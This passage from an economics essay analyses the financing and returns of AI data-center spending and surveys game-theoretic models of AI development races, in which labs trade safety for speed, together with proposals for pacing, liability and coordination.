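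*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects about $10.3 trillion of AI investment from 2025 through 2032, an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the American booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecommunications.

But data-center spending will leave less behind than railroads or fiber did if the builders fail. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data center itself and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. Only the last two, about a third of the total, last roughly as long as a railroad or a cable. Fiber could sit unused for years and still be useful when demand caught up. If chips lose 25% of their value each year, those that sit idle for five years lose about three quarters of it. Buildings with a power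 connection may hold their value well, because suitable sites are scarce. Trained models and research methods can also outlast the company that paid for them, if it published them or someone else acquires them.

### What passes to suppliers and staff

Part of the capex is a transfer to suppliers, who receive it as profit. NVIDIA, the main designer of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, of which $77.5 billion, or about 67%, was operating profit. About 25% of revenue covered the cost of the products, and 8% covered research and other operating expenses. NVIDIA expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

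Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of those sales. If sales to them were as profitable as the rest, they earned NVIDIA about $40 billion in operating profit. This equals roughly a fifth of the five hyperscalers' forecast capex for an average quarter of 2026, although NVIDIA's hyperscale customers may not be exactly the same five companies. Some of the profit is a normal return on earlier research and capital, so the rent is smaller. But NVIDIA's costs include its suppliers' profits, which may also contain rents.

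In the invented contest above, suppose suppliers keep 20 cents of every dollar spent as rent. The firms still lose $800 billion, but $320 billion of that goes to suppliers. Society then breaks even with a spillover of 30 cents per dollar instead of 50.

Supplier profits don't always measure a pure transfer, though. If an AI company outbids a phone maker for memory chips, society loses the value those chips would have had in phones, which may be far more than they cost to make. AI demand has been pushing up prices for two years, and the increases are now reaching consumer electronics, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026). Large rents also lead rival chip designers to spend real resources trying to capture NVIDIA's profits. That spending may produce better chips or merely divide the same profits differently.

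Part of a researcher's pay can also be a transfer. If someone would do the same work for $1 million and a bidding war raises the salary to $10 million, the extra $9 million moves from shareholders to the researcher. But if the higher pay draws that person away from medical research, society also loses the work they would have done there.

The effect on GDP is little evidence of whether the spending is worthwhile, because building a useless data center would raise GDP as much as building a useful one. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the buildout had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% with the stock market boom that came with it. Investment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that 75% of this went to imports, which add to production abroad instead. His estimates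 include the demand that the buildout creates but not any productivity gains.

Money that the United States pays to foreign suppliers leaves the country, even the part that is rent and so only a transfer for the world as a whole. Furman also notes that the boom arrived when the economy was already at full employment by the Federal Reserve's measure, so data centers compete with other projects for workers and finance. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. To the extent that the AI boom caused this fall, the country lost factories, offices and homes that would otherwise have been built.

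## What does the race cost when firms can also compete by taking risks?

A company can get ahead in AI by spending more, but also by testing less, releasing sooner or moving researchers from safety work to the next model. Cutting safety work saves the company time and money but raises the chance of a serious accident, and people outside the company bear much of that risk.

### A race with safety at stake

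*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of this problem. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

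A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. The number μ sets how much capability matters. When μ is small, the teams are close in capability, and a team can overtake most of its rivals by taking fewer safety precautions.

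Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains ε·se/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail. That costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

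se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = e = 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The table also shows the results when teams know more and when enmity is lower.

| Probability of disaster (μ = 1) | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
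| Each team knows its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| All teams know everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams that learn they are weak take less care. With μ = e = 1, a team that knows only its own capability c chooses safety s = c/n, where n is the number of teams. The strongest possible team, with c = 1, chooses the same safety as it would if it knew no team's capability, and every other team chooses less. When all capabilities are public, the leader can set its safety as high as its lead and stay ahead even if the runner-up cuts its own safety to zero. That lead averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

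These results depend heavily on e. A team that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing has e = 0.1. With μ = 1, all the teams in a race of up to ten such teams would choose complete safety if none knew any team's capability, including its own. The alarming figures apply to teams that fear a rival's success almost as much as a catastrophe, or that doubt their own shortcuts are likely to cause one.

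More teams usually mean more risk, but the risk can fall when each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, it falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### Money and safety as bids

In the safety race with μ = e = 1 and no information, the teams destroy (n − 1)/n of the prize's expected value, the same share that firms spend in a Tullock contest with r = 1. The exact match depends on those values of μ and e, but the incentive is similar in both contests. Each contestant gives up something it values to raise its chance of winning at the others' expense, and their efforts largely cancel out.

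A firm that loses a spending race has still spent its money, whereas a losing team's cut in safety does no harm in this model, because only the winner builds its AI. However, some of the money in a spending race goes to suppliers as profit or pays for useful computing, while a disaster destroys the prize for everyone.

Competing by taking risks can also destroy much more than the prize. In an invented example, the prize is worth $1,000 billion, and a disaster would destroy it and cost people outside the industry $20,000 billion. If racing adds 10 percentage points to the probability of disaster, the contestants' expected loss is $100 billion and the outsiders' is $2,000 billion, twice the value of the prize. Firms that can quit at no cost won't knowingly spend more than the prize is worth, but outsiders' losses have no similar limit.

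Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include spending, so its effect on risk has to be inferred. One way to add spending is to let it change capability, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) defines as how fast a firm could develop AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. If every firm buys the same increase in capability, the gaps between them don't change, so with public capabilities the risk doesn't change either. If spending instead makes capability matter more, the risk falls. For five teams without information, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers it from 80% to 60%. But if a laggard spends enough to get closer to the leader and everyone can see it, the risk rises. At e = 1, cutting the leader's margin from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the probability of disaster from 60% to 90%. The effect of a large capex total on safety therefore depends on which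 firms are spending and how far apart they are.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, include resources and market structure in a model of this kind. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives.

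When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they can put the extra resources into safety as well as speed, but it raises the risk when there are more. On this account, limits on computing power could backfire in a concentrated industry.

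If quitting doesn't protect a firm, one remedy is to make each developer pay for the danger it creates. *The Suicide Region* (2025) derives a level of private liability that would make waiting worthwhile again. Firms would have to pay something before a disaster, perhaps through compulsory insurance, because a firm destroyed by a catastrophe can't pay damages.

### Would rivals stop together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered, "I think so." In a separate exchange, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said "I would prefer that," but he was agreeing to a slightly slower pace, not a pause, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. He added that an enforceable agreement would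 be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the two remarks together as evidence that each firm would slow down if its rivals did.

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two such firms would stop. In their leading example, technology levels x₁ and x₂ rise steadily until each firm stops for good. Firm 1 earns a share exp(γx₁) / (exp(γx₁) + exp(γx₂)) of a prize worth A₀·exp(βx₁), and firm 2's income has the same form. This is a Tullock contest if one measures technology by exp(x), with γ in place of r. The symbols are:

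- β, the rate at which the prize grows as a firm's own technology improves
- γ, how strongly a technological lead raises a firm's share
- λ₀, the disaster rate at the start
- κ, the rate at which the disaster rate grows as the technology advances

A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. The danger lasts until both have stopped, after which they keep earning from what they have built.

When the firms are level, a little more development raises a firm's income at the proportional rate β + γ/2, where β comes from the larger prize and γ/2 from a larger share. At time t the disaster rate is λ₀·exp(κt). Once it reaches β + γ/2, a firm no longer wants to continue if its rival has stopped. Solving for t gives a ceiling on how far the technology can advance:

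(1/κ) · log((β + γ/2) / λ₀)

With β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, the ceiling is about 1.0 at γ = 0 and about 3.5 at γ = 1. The cumulative chance of disaster is 22% by the first ceiling and 78% by the second. Two firms acting as one would stop at about 1.0 for any γ, because one firm's gain in share is the other's loss. At γ = 1, all development between 1.0 and 3.5 therefore harms the firms themselves.

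The ceiling holds only if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, because a firm that stops at the ceiling then knows its rival will stop too. If detection takes time, the firm that stops first loses income while its rival pulls ahead, and it is still exposed to the danger. When detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. Firms do stop if detection is fast, but each prefers to stop second, so they overshoot the ceiling by an amount that shrinks as detection gets faster.

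How slow detection must be to sustain endless racing depends on the model's parameters. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a disaster takes one unit of time to arrive on average, and endless racing is self-enforcing only if detection takes more than 15 units. Slow detection alone would rarely sustain endless racing in that example.

Doubt about the rival can be worse than delay. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops. Stopping first may then only lose it income. With the same numbers and an average detection time of 2, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium if each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria. Above 17%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is capped, and at 50% the cap is about 4%. A firm would have to be extremely suspicious to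 race forever in this example, though smaller doubts would matter if the technology were less dangerous.

Faster detection doesn't always help when trust is low, because it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, both can stop at once when the average detection lag is 3. At a lag of 1, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium, and at a lag of 0.5 they can coordinate again.

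A real lab could resume work after a pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this and assumes that safety research progresses at a fixed speed. In the model, firms race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When the danger is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

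In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information increases the danger. The teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. In a race that continues over time, a firm can also use information to reward a rival's restraint and respond to its cheating.

Support for slowing down grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition asked Washington to back international tools for pacing development, but Fortune (2026) noted that it didn't ask any company to slow down yet. By September, Amodei was calling for slower gains in capability (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Such public statements may build trust between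 rivals, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do if it had to stop first.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Even without a prize for finishing first, a lab might go too fast, because it bears only part of the risk it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate this effect from the effect of the contest. In his model, three labs choose how much of their computing to devote to making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs.

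In the baseline, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all labs follow a shared rule that maximizes their joint payoff, this takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. Making the prize independent of speed lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the difference. But if each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards explains only 39% of the difference. The contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the difference between them.

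The 75% risk is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their computing to capability research and sets the strength of the contest to match that share, so part of the contest's importance is assumed. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, the contest explains 44% of the difference, averaged over the two orders, down from 65%.

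Making the contest less decisive, so that a head start matters half as much, cuts the baseline risk from 75% to 49%. The same change would also reduce wasteful spending in a Tullock contest, so customers might reduce both the risk and the waste by spreading their business among labs.

One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. If the lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the risk falls to 57%. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, too, rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down. But a lab has to give up much of its chance at the prize for a modest reduction in risk.

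Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed. If it led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to 4%.

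Competition doesn't always reduce safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Companies that use AI models bear the cost of such failures, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The company that supplies the model may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that rivalry can make firms release models too early, but can also make them delay release to learn from each other's experiments. Neither result is very reassuring about a catastrophe that would leave no survivors to learn from it.

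None of these models measures how a lab's safety effort changes when data-center spending rises. Fudenberg and Koh give development no direct cost. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide, and progress in safety research depends on its share of computing, not the amount. More data-center spending could make labs less careful if large bills push them to release products sooner. It could also make them safer if cheaper computing lets them run more tests. Telling these effects apart would require figures for each lab's safety staff, testing time and computing from before and after its spending rose.
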